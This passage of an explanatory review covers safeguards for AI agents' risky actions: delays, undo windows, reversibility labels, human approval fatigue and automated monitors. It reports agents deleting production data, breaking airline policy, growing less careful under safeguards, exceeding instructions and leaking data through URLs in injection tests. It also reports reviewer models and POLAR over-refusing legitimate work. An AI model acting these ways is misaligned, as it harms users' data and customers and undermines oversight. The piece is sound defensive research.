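Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each included a risky action. In one, a routine-looking helper command changed the settings for remote login. In another, a cleanup deleted far more files than the policy allowed. The unprotected agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, carried out the risky action in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while stand-ins for existing defences, such as tool rules and output filters, stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26.

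The perfect score warrants some caution because the team built the workflows around the same five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover. The result shows that the mechanism can enforce rules against dangers its designers foresaw, which is more than the alternatives managed. Cordon did little harm to ordinary work. The agent solved 90% of a set of τ-bench tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and it solved all of a set of command-line tasks either way.

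Risky workflows averaged 25.6 seconds without protection and 31.4 seconds with Cordon when a preset policy approved every request. When the policy rejected the requests, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped early. Comparing these figures with the times that exclude approvals suggests that approval took about 12 or 13 seconds per task. A careful human reviewer could take far longer.

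Cordon might have stopped the PocketOS deletion without any delay. It blocks network access from an agent's commands unless a tool has declared which hosts it needs. The request would have failed if Railway wasn't among the declared hosts. Otherwise, the outcome would have depended on whether the policy had a rule about deleting volumes. Like Atomix, Cordon protects only against actions that pass through it.

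### When the check is wrong

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied mistakes that the agents themselves made, whereas Atomix's faults came from tools and Cordon's risks came from workflows that the researchers had designed to go wrong. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it, and were tested on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In 60 of 540 conversations (11.1%), agents without any checks made a change that the task required them to withhold. Typically, the agent cancelled a flight reservation in violation of the airline's policy. The rate was 19.3% in the airline tasks, many of which tempt the agent to break a rule, and 0.8% in the retail tasks.

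Im then added a second model to review each change before it took effect. In the strictest version, the agent had two chances to correct a rejected change before the software blocked the change and ended the conversation. This did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the retail tasks with GPT-4.1, it turned 17 correct outcomes into failures and only four failures into correct outcomes, though the difference could be due to chance.

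Im traced two of these failures to the information the reviewing model received. In one case, the model rejected a legitimate order change five times, so the customer didn't get the change even though the agent had done nothing wrong. The model rejected it mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a record, and the software passed on only the first 800 characters.

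A stronger reviewer does not necessarily solve this. Im also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge finished conversations. It passed six of 11 forbidden changes when it didn't have the policy document. Given the document, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of 55 conversations that people had judged fully correct. If an agent's actions had to wait for approval from a reviewer like that, most of the good work would be held up.

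False alarms matter less when the agent can simply retry a rejected step. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that keeps only the steps that pass validation and retries the others. It scored 10.6% better than leading agents, including Claude Code. That agent works mostly in its own workspace, where retries don't inconvenience anyone, but they would inconvenience a customer waiting for an order change.

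Agents may also become less careful when they know about a safeguard. Li added software that told agents it would check whether an action had already happened before repeating it, but the check could not detect a request that was still on its way. In those cases, GPT-6 Sol asked a human for help 3% of the time, down from 12%, and duplicate actions rose from 50% to 71%. In the simple model, this means the protection raised the error rate r.

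### A condition or a clock

Atomix holds an agent's actions until a condition is met, whereas the email program holds each message for a fixed thirty seconds. Li's experiments allow a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches. They used six simulated services, including billing and mail, and a simulated clock that could run through hours quickly.

The difficult case is a request that times out but is still on its way. The agent checks whether the payment went through, finds nothing and sends it again. Then both requests arrive and the customer pays twice.

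If the agent knows that a request takes at most Δ to arrive and that new payments appear in the records within λ, it can wait for Δ + λ and then check the records. Li proves that without a known limit, checking can never be fully reliable. Suppose an agent always replaces a lost request within some time T. A request that isn't lost could still arrive later than T + λ, however long T is. Until the agent sends the replacement, it can't tell this request from a lost one, so it sends the replacement and the payment happens twice.

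When every late request took 90 seconds, a wait of 60 seconds gave the right outcome in 43% of cases and a wait of 120 seconds in 99%. A fixed wait works very well if the length of the delay is known in advance. Li then varied the delays from 40 seconds to two hours.

| What the software did before allowing a repeat | Every action done exactly once | Average simulated time per task |
|---|---|---|
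| No added wait | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Waited 5 minutes, then checked | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Waited 15 minutes, then checked | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Waited 1 hour, then checked | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Waited until the late request had landed | 99% | 19.5 minutes |
| Attached a key to each request | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting for the event took less than half as long as the one-hour wait and worked more often. But Li gave that software access to the simulation's hidden state, which no real program has. A real program would need another way to tell when the event had happened.

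The key in the last row is a label that lets a service detect a repeated request and carry it out only once. It made the long wait unnecessary, but it works only where the service accepts keys, and it doesn't prevent actions that were wrong the first time.

A condition can also fail because a program reports it wrongly. When Mohammadi and colleagues made the orchestrator move the frontier too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order, and when it never moved the frontier, all 200 waited indefinitely. An agent that hangs can hold up others in the same way until the orchestrator times out, so even a system built on conditions needs a time limit. When the limit is reached, the system should abort the held action, because releasing it would let actions commit unchecked whenever there was a stall.

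A minimum delay allows time to catch a mistake that nobody wrote a rule for, which no condition in these experiments does. A designer can require both, releasing a held action only when its conditions are met and the minimum time has passed. For a single deletion like the one at PocketOS, the conditions would be met almost immediately, so the delay would provide nearly all the protection. In a long booking task, meeting the conditions might take longer than the minimum time, which would then add no further delay.

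## Which agent actions can be undone

A designer who wants a minimum delay must choose whether to put it before or after the action. A delay after the action, called an undo window, usually delays work less, but it works only if someone can restore the previous state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) sorts agents' actions by how fully they can be undone and gives draft labels to 536 tools on 20 servers that agents can connect to.

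| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Tools | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading rows from a database | 333 | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the saved earlier state | Committing a change in Git, which keeps versions of code | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a bounded cost | Creating a database table | 18 | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
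| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | 39 | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it | Changing rows in a database with no saved copy | 115 | Never act without explicit permission |

An action belongs in R1 only if the system saved the whole earlier state, the agent's user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

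The PocketOS deletion met only one of these conditions. Railway apparently held a full copy of the data, but Crane could not restore it without Railway's staff. By Saturday, outsiders had also acted on the change, because customers had turned up at rental desks that had no record of them. Restoring the database did not undo that disruption. The 48-hour window now lets a Railway customer restore a volume without staff help, but it can't prevent outsiders from noticing missing data.

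An action's reversibility class describes what happens when the tool does what the agent asked. Removing an old mirror of a project, for example, is harmless if the project itself survives. But in September, Claude Code's script for removing such a mirror also deleted the working files, which nobody could have predicted from a label on the intended action.

### Restoration and compensation

Unlike restoration, compensation leaves something behind that the user has to accept, though it can be trivial. For example, if an agent creates a table with automatic row numbers in SQLite, a small database program, SQLite also creates an internal table to keep count. Deleting the new table leaves the internal one behind, empty. Users are unlikely to mind, but the database is not quite as it was, so Waghmare and Sufi count this as compensation.

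Cancelling a flight may only partly undo the purchase. Suppose an agent buys the wrong $400 ticket and the airline charges $50 to cancel. Catching the error in time then saves $350. In the simple model, the loss that a timely catch prevents shrinks from L to L − m, where m is the loss that remains after the compensating action. If m is close to L, the window prevents little loss, however long it lasts.

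*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) builds a theory on the same distinction, examining what an agent loses by adapting when its user changes the instructions halfway through a job. The agent loses nothing by abandoning actions that left the world unchanged, and reversing an action requires only the step that undoes it. Compensable actions that conflict with the new instructions cause a loss that no agent can avoid, and irreversible ones make the new instructions impossible to satisfy in full. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so it is more a careful statement of the problem than a discovery. It does show that a cleverer agent will not help, since better planning cannot unsend an email. The remedy is to change the tools or delay the irreversible steps.

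One set of experiments gives some idea of what compensation fails to recover. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, an agent planned an event, arranged travel or published a report, and a new instruction contradicted something it had just done. An agent that knew the final instructions from the start scored 3.79 out of 5 for quality. One that undid or compensated for the conflicting step and then replanned scored 3.07. Starting again from scratch scored about the same, 3.17, but discarded 11.4 finished actions per run, compared with 0.8 for undoing or compensating.

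Under the theory, an action is reversible if an inverse exists, regardless of who can carry it out, so the theory has no equivalent of R3. By that definition the PocketOS deletion was reversible all along, even though Crane had no way to reverse it until Railway stepped in.

### How common reversible actions are

Of the 536 tools, 333 (62%) change nothing outside the agent. Of the other 203, 115 are in R4 and only 31 are in R1. If the labels are right, a plain undo window suits about 15% of the tools that have outside effects.

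There is good reason to doubt the labels, especially those in the middle of the scale. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft labels, and Sufi put most of the other tools in a higher class. The sample exaggerates the disagreement because it included every R1 and R2 tool. Weighting it to the registry's actual mix gives agreement of about 74%.

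The reviewer confirmed 28 of 34 labels in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but only one of the 31 in R1. Fifteen of the R1 labels moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The disagreements were partly about whether an outsider might notice a change and who could reverse it. The review was not independent, because Sufi, the reviewer, is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches from an AI system's suggestions. A designer has to know whether an action is restorable before relying on an undo window, and these labels do little to establish that.

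Tool makers' labels don't settle whether an action can be undone either. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets makers label a tool as read-only or destructive. These labels implied a different class for 118 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare. MCP also has no label for compensation.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, often without being able to distinguish real actions from tests, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. If the estimate is roughly right, delaying only irreversible actions would hold up about one call in 125. That share is small, but it would be much larger for a company whose agents mostly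 write to customers.

### What a gate would have stopped

Waghmare and Sufi also tested their classes on 2,158 recorded runs to see where a gate would have paused the agent to ask for approval. The runs came from τ²-bench and from AgentDojo, a test that hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

The gate requests confirmation before any action in R2 or above. Once an agent has read data, the gate also treats a visit to an unapproved website as R4, because the agent can leak a secret by including it in the web address it requests.

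| Rule | Harmful actions paused, of 29 | Approval points in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Ask according to the classes | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The five classes caught 11 more harmful actions than the simple read/write rule but also caused nine more interruptions. The whole gain came from treating web visits as suspect. Without that, the classes did no better than asking before every write (last row).

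They also spared the user few interruptions. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt. The average harmless run had 1.6 approval points. If each meant a 7.6-hour wait, and the waits came one after another, the run would take about 12 hours longer.

The 29 paused actions can't be counted as 29 prevented attacks, because in a replay nobody answers the prompt and the recording continues. A real person might have approved the action, perhaps without reading the request. A real agent might have responded to a refusal by finding another way to do the same damage. The attacks succeeded in 47 recordings, but Waghmare and Sufi could tie the success to a particular action in only 29 of them, so the perfect score leaves out 18 successful attacks.

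### When undoing erases a colleague's work

Restoring an earlier version of a file can undo an agent's mistake but also erase later work. Suppose an agent puts the wrong delivery address in a shared contract at nine o'clock, and a colleague adds a payment clause further down at eleven. At three, somebody notices the address and restores the copy saved just before nine. This corrects the address but deletes the payment clause. Comparing the file with the saved copy won't reveal the loss, because the two are identical.

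Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this with four small text files and three methods of undoing the agent's edit. All three worked every time when nobody edited the file after the agent. When someone else had since changed a different paragraph, restoring the whole saved copy erased that person's work in all four files. A cautious method, which restores a file only if nobody has changed it since the agent's edit, left all four for a person to sort out. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version and removes only the agent's changes, succeeded in all four. When both edits were on the same line, the merge, like the cautious method, left the file unchanged.

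In Git, the usual undo command moves the branch back by one commit, so it can remove the wrong person's change. If a contributor commits on top of an agent's commit, the command removes the contributor's commit and leaves the agent's in place. The contributor's file is still on the disk, so the work isn't lost, but the agent's mistake also remains. In another test, undoing a commit that completed a merge of two branches restored the files but not Git's record that a merge had been under way.

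The database tests had similar results. If an agent creates a table and a colleague adds a row, deleting the table to undo this also deletes the colleague's row. When an agent changed existing rows, the database's rollback command did nothing because the change had already been committed. Restoring the old values worked if the software had saved them beforehand and replaced a value only if it was still the one the agent had written. If a colleague had since changed the same row, this method kept the colleague's value.

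These cases show that an undo command may work perfectly in a demonstration and destroy data a few hours later. They were few, small and chosen to test particular claims, so they can't show how often undo commands go wrong in real use.

A little notation explains the difference. Let s be the original state, a the agent's change and b the colleague's. Zhai and colleagues call a reversible if it has an inverse a⁻¹ such that

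a⁻¹(a(s)) = s

If an agent makes edit a to a document in state s and a colleague then makes edit b, the document is in state b(a(s)). The user wants b(s), which keeps the colleague's work and removes the agent's. Restoring the snapshot from before the agent's edit gives s, which loses the colleague's work too. Applying the inverse of the agent's edit gives a⁻¹(b(a(s))), which equals b(s) if applying a⁻¹ and b in either order gives the same result. Edits to separate paragraphs usually meet this condition, but edits to the same line usually don't.

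*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment that fits this, studied agents that change their own settings and tools. In 300 tasks, the researchers tried to undo one change while keeping a valid later one. Restoring everything failed in all 300, inevitably, because it also removed the later change. Restoring only the parts that the first change had touched worked in all 300 when the later change was elsewhere, and in 159 when it was in the same part of the settings.

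A language model that wrote its own undo procedure did worse, with 243 and 131 successes. *CoAgent* (2026), a proposal for coordinating several agents, claims, however, that an agent can produce an inverse for almost every change it makes to outside systems. That may be true if a follow-up email correcting the first one counts as an inverse, but the correction compensates for the first email rather than undoing it.

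### Why a longer window brings more conflicts

The longer a change stands, the more likely it is that somebody has built on it. Suppose people notice errors at the rate λ, as in the simple model, and colleagues edit the same file at a steady rate μ. The share of errors that somebody notices within a window of d hours, before any colleague has edited the file, is

λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ+μ)d))

The table is based on three assumptions: errors take two hours to detect on average, colleagues make one edit every eight hours on average, and people undo an error as soon as they notice it.

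| Undo window | Errors noticed in time | Noticed before any later edit | Noticed after a later edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 39% | 37% | 2% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 57% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 98% | 79% | 19% |
| 48 hours | 100% | 80% | 20% |

Lengthening the window from two hours to eight lets people catch another 35% of errors, but more than a third of those are caught after a colleague's edit, and undoing them by restoring a snapshot destroys the colleague's work. If the mean detection time is two days, people catch only one error in seven before a later edit, even with an unlimited window.

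The risk of conflicts with later changes is a reason to use selective undo and to make the software check for those changes before it restores anything. Locking the file until the window closes would also prevent conflicts, but nobody could work on it in the meantime. The risk doesn't justify preferring short windows, because catching an error late is still better than being unable to reverse it.

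An agent's own later work also makes its earlier actions harder to undo. In simulations without a real language model, Zhai and colleagues varied when the user's correction arrived. Their selective method discarded about 0.5 finished actions if the correction came just after the first hard-to-reverse step, and 2.1 if it came after all such steps.

### Where snapshots stop

The snapshots in *Parallax* follow the principle that no action within a system's own control should be truly irreversible. The software protects the snapshots from the agent and restores one when the user asks. A snapshot can turn an R4 action into an R1 action, as with the database rows whose old values the software had saved. Adding snapshots is probably the easiest improvement for most designers to make.

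By default, the software keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days, and the limit on copies may matter more than the time limit. The September script deleted about 540 files a second, so if each deletion needed its own copy, an agent working at that speed would reach 100 copies in about a fifth of a second. The tests of *Parallax* measured how well it blocks attacks, so they don't show how well the copies would help it recover from one.

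The undo features of coding agents have similar gaps. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose quick undo list holds 50 operations and covers only those performed with the agent's own file tools. The agent therefore also saves a hidden Git copy at every step that changes files. Anthropic warns in Claude Code's documentation that the rewind feature does not track files changed by shell commands. The September deletion came from a script, and rewind probably misses changes of that kind.

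A partial undo is still useful if the user knows that it is partial. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes software for agents that operate screens, proposes a rollback dialog that marks each step the software can't automatically compensate for. Without such a warning, a user might see the files restored and forget that the agent also sent an email.

### Choosing between a window and a wait

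An undo window suits changes to systems the user controls, such as file edits, new settings and deletions from storage. The software has to save the old state before the agent acts and let the user restore it without help. It should also check for later work that restoring the old state could overwrite. An undo window can suit compensable actions too, but the other party often sets its length. A hotel booking, for example, can be cancelled for free only until the hotel's deadline, so the user gains little from a window that runs past it.

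Emails to outsiders, publications, payments that settle at once and deletions without a copy need the delay before they happen, either as a fixed wait or as staged commitment. So do many changes to passwords and access rights, because they may lock out the person who would have to reverse them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* sensibly calls for more evidence and more independent review the harder an action is to repair.

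Waiting before an action has a serious weakness because there is no damage yet for anyone to notice. Crane's ten minutes, for instance, began when the data vanished. Detection times measured after damage are therefore too short for setting the length of a wait before the action.

Refusing every action that lacks an undo would avoid the problem, but it would also block legitimate requests. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested software that looks for a way to reverse each change before allowing it. The software scores the reversing steps by the weakest one and refuses the change if that score is below 0.80. Across six models and three kinds of customer-service task, average task scores rose in eight of 18 combinations. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, but the strongest model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Task scores measure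 completion, not harm, so it's unclear from them how many refusals prevented a mistake and how many blocked a legitimate request. Delaying these actions instead of refusing them would eventually let the legitimate requests through.

A delay cannot undo a disclosure that has already happened, though changing a leaked password limits the damage. Delays also fail to stop leaks through actions that look like reading, such as the web visits in the replay, because designers have no obvious reason to delay those actions.

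Some errors can be discovered only through their effects. If an agent addresses an email to the wrong Maria Schmidt and both addresses look plausible, a reviewer may miss the mistake whether the email is held for an hour or a week, and the recipient will be the first to notice it.

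## Whether people use the time they are given

A delay before an action helps only if someone looks at the action during that time. The closest evidence on whether people do this comes from coding agents, which may ask a person for permission dozens of times a day. An approval prompt sets no minimum delay, but people's answers show how carefully they read while an agent waits.

### How people answer prompts

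According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the prompts from the company's coding agent. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic suspects approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless.

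The later post also describes an experiment, which is more informative. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work through a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

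The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers guarding their own data might do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote, because it announced in the same post that an automated check will replace most prompts by default. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. At the 1.6 approval points per harmless run that Waghmare and Sufi counted, a user would reach 50 prompts after only about 31 runs.

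Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. About half of the active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these users had allowed everything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad as allowing everything, because a Python script can do things like delete a database.

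Some of OpenAI's staff do the same. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority of internal users let the company's agent run any command beginning with "python". People who do this to avoid clicking to approve commands will probably also switch off a delay of several hours if the software lets them.

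Some users who stop approving each action watch the agent and interrupt it instead. In Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5% to about 9%, over roughly the same range of experience. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder interprets the same figures as more freedom without much more intervention.

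Both readings are possible, because an interruption does not always mean that the user caught a mistake. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about a third of interruptions, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Part of the difference is surely due to people rejecting plans for ordinary reasons, such as preferring another approach. Still, it suggests that people will consider a question about what the agent is trying to do, even after they have stopped reading its individual commands.

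### What a wait could add

A wait could improve on an instant prompt in three ways. New information might arrive, for example when a colleague says they still need the table the agent is about to delete. The reviewer might think for longer about what is already on the screen. A second person might also review the action.

The best evidence that waiting gives new information time to arrive comes from Li's simulated payments, where the pause let a delayed request show up in the records before the agent repeated it. But software did the checking, not a person.

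A delay doesn't by itself ensure that a second person reviews a change. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 changes written by coding agents and merged by fairly established projects in May and June 2026. GitHub showed no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. Changes by the agent Jules took a median of over an hour to merge, and 37.5% had a human reviewer. Changes by GitHub Copilot took a median of 43 minutes, and 78.3% had one. The samples are small, but the extra time for Jules evidently didn't lead to more human review. A team that wants a second person to check changes has to assign a reviewer.

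The experiments on forced waiting deal almost entirely with whether one person reasons better when made to slow down.

### Making people wait or think first

The standard starting point is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), a study of "cognitive forcing", or designing an interface so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. In the study, 199 online workers looked at photos of meals. For each one, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI helped them and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

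Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others got one of three forcing designs: they had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. Another group had no AI.

| Picking the ingredient | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
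| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Accuracy over all questions barely changed, so participants must have done slightly worse when the AI was right, by about five percentage points on a rough calculation. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They liked and trusted the system slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance.

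These results give limited support for a timed wait. They pool all three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so the 30-second wait might have contributed little. The wait also came before the suggestion appeared, so participants could use it to form their own opinion, whereas someone reviewing an agent's queued action sees the agent's choice from the start. The reviewer can also leave, but participants had to wait the full 30 seconds to finish a paid task.

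A newer experiment tested ways to make people think about an AI's plan without imposing a timed wait. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging a draft, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, others had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both appeared to be no better and possibly worse. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a company that chose its safeguard by asking users would probably have picked a less effective one.

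Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had earlier found a milder version of this. When the AI was wrong, forcing clearly improved the full answer (ingredient and replacement together) only for participants who enjoyed such thinking. *Who Does What?* also mentions research in which forcing made people defer to the AI more.

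Waiting may even make people trust the AI more. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 participants do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin each answer. The length of the wait didn't change how they used the chatbot, but participants who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated its answers as more thoughtful and useful than participants who waited 2 seconds did. Many took the pause as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though the longer waits frustrated some. The experiment didn't measure errors, but if people treat a pause as evidence of care, a reviewer might be less critical of an action because the system had held it.

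This effect doesn't seem to carry over to everyday use. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 324,029 conversations on a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Busy servers slowed some answers regardless of their content. The slower answers did not win more votes, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. But when the first exchange took twice as long, visitors were 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. Asking a second question is one of the easiest ways to check the first answer, though many second questions have other purposes.

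Together, these experiments suggest that asking the reviewer a specific question works better than making them wait. For a pending deletion, the question might be "Which service uses this volume?" The PocketOS agent had guessed the answer to that question and got it wrong.

### A reviewer's day

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful, and each review takes two minutes. If five people split the reviews evenly, each would do 200 a day, which would take six hours and 40 minutes. One person could review just the 20 least reversible actions in 40 minutes.

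Reviewing the short list may even catch more harmful actions. Suppose that reviewers catch 17% of harmful actions in their first 50 reviews of the day and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. Five people who read everything would then catch 8% on average. One person who reads only the 20 actions on the short list would do a fiftieth of the work and catch 17% of the harmful actions on it. The short list therefore works better if it includes at least 47% of all harmful actions.

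Careful reviewers who spent two minutes on each action would presumably catch more than the testers did. Reading everything would catch the most if their attention never flagged, but it would take 50 times as long as reading a list of 20 actions. The list also has to contain the right actions. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated from its customers' traffic, that is about eight a day, so the list has room for all of them and a dozen doubtful cases. Labelling is the weak point, since Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels often put an action in the wrong class. A harmful action that is correctly left off the list should at least be easier to reverse, so an undo window can deal with many of those.

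Most companies won't assign five people to this. If a reviewer has H minutes a day, the agents produce n held actions a day and each review takes t minutes, the share that the reviewer can read is

min(1, H/(nt))

The length of the delay does not appear in this formula. A longer delay gives reviewers time to return from lunch or a weekend, but it doesn't let them read more actions per day. If they can't keep up with the actions under a one-day delay, a two-day delay leaves them with a queue twice as long.

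The next table is calculated for one reviewer with two hours a day, using the testers' catch rates again and assuming that the harmful action is always among those held.

| Actions held per day | Review time needed | Share read | Chance of catching the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 minutes | 100% | 17% |
| 60 | 2 hours | 100% | 15% |
| 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 30% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes | 6% | 0.9% |

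If a company's agents have 1,000 actions held each day and people can read only 60 of them, a fixed wait lets the other 940 through unread. Staged commitment that requires a person's approval would stop those 940, but the agents would then complete only 60 actions a day. Somebody would soon relax the rule or start approving actions without reading them.

### Letting software watch

Software doesn't get tired, so it could read every action and leave only the doubtful ones to people. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a small language model that does this. Before each step, it looks at the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and the proposed action, then chooses to execute, ask or refuse.

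The developer can adjust how readily it asks. If refusal is the likeliest of the three choices, the model refuses regardless of the setting. Otherwise, it compares the probabilities of executing, p_E, and asking, p_A, and lets the action run only if

p_E/(p_E + p_A) ≥ τ

Suppose the model gives 60% to executing, 30% to asking and 10% to refusing. The ratio is 0.67, so the action runs if τ is 0.5, but the user gets a question if τ is 0.68, the value used in the main test. The τ that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password store and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

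Each check took 1.57 seconds per step, while the agent took 3.75 seconds. The model triggered a question for 5.05% of the actions it should have let run, and let through 4.96% of those that needed a question. It refused 92.7% of the actions it should have refused. On an email service that was not in its training data, the rate of needless questions rose to 16.5% and the rate of missed ones to 7.7%. Two other language models wrote the reference answers, but Chen, Hu and Wang checked the whole test set themselves.

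At these rates, 1,000 mostly harmless actions a day would produce about 50 needless questions, which would take an hour and 40 minutes to review. On the unfamiliar service, there would be about 165, which would take five and a half hours. Both are far fewer than 1,000 but more than the list of 20. A question also helps only if the person reads it. If the software asks about 95% of doubtful harmful actions and people refuse 17% of those, about 16% of the doubtful harmful actions are stopped. The software gives a reason with each question, which may help people notice the danger, but the tests didn't measure how people answered.

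The screening at OpenAI interrupts people much less. In a sample of 10,000 actions that Trębacz and colleagues describe, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do little damage. The other 720 would otherwise have needed a person's approval. A separate agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, the first agent found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times. At that rate, a company with 1,000 actions a day would get about one question every three days, which leaves people time to consider each one. However, the software decides nearly everything. In tests, the separate agent caught 90.3% of artificial examples of an agent overstepping its instructions.

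In the study where testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that it had allowed. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the check stopped only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by mistake. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, a higher miss rate than in the study. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

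In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the project's history. The user can quickly say whether they meant that, if they read the question. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

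Software can also check for damage after an action, during an undo window. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that does this after each step an agent takes. For example, if the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, the system instructs it to delete the copy. In tests, the system detected over 90% of incidents and repaired over 95%. However, it checks only for damage that someone has written a rule for, and it relies on the agent that caused the damage to recognise it. An agent that deletes a live database after mistaking it for a test database may report no damage.

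If software checks the actions, most need a delay of only a few seconds. Once the check has finished, waiting longer adds nothing unless new information arrives or a person looks. It makes more sense to hold an action for hours only when the software flags it for a person to review, and to cancel the action if nobody responds.

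## Forced pauses in automated finance

Traders can't override an exchange's trading halt, whereas developers can usually switch off a prompt that annoys them. Some blockchain lending services also delay every change to their rules by days, even urgent ones. Finance therefore has a public, time-stamped record of what happens when people and programs can't avoid a delay.

### A five-second halt in 2010

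On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. This flash crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The E-mini trades only on the electronic platform of the exchange operator CME Group.

The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, gives the official account of that day. CFTC staff investigated with staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that account at length and adds an analysis of the day's E-mini trades.

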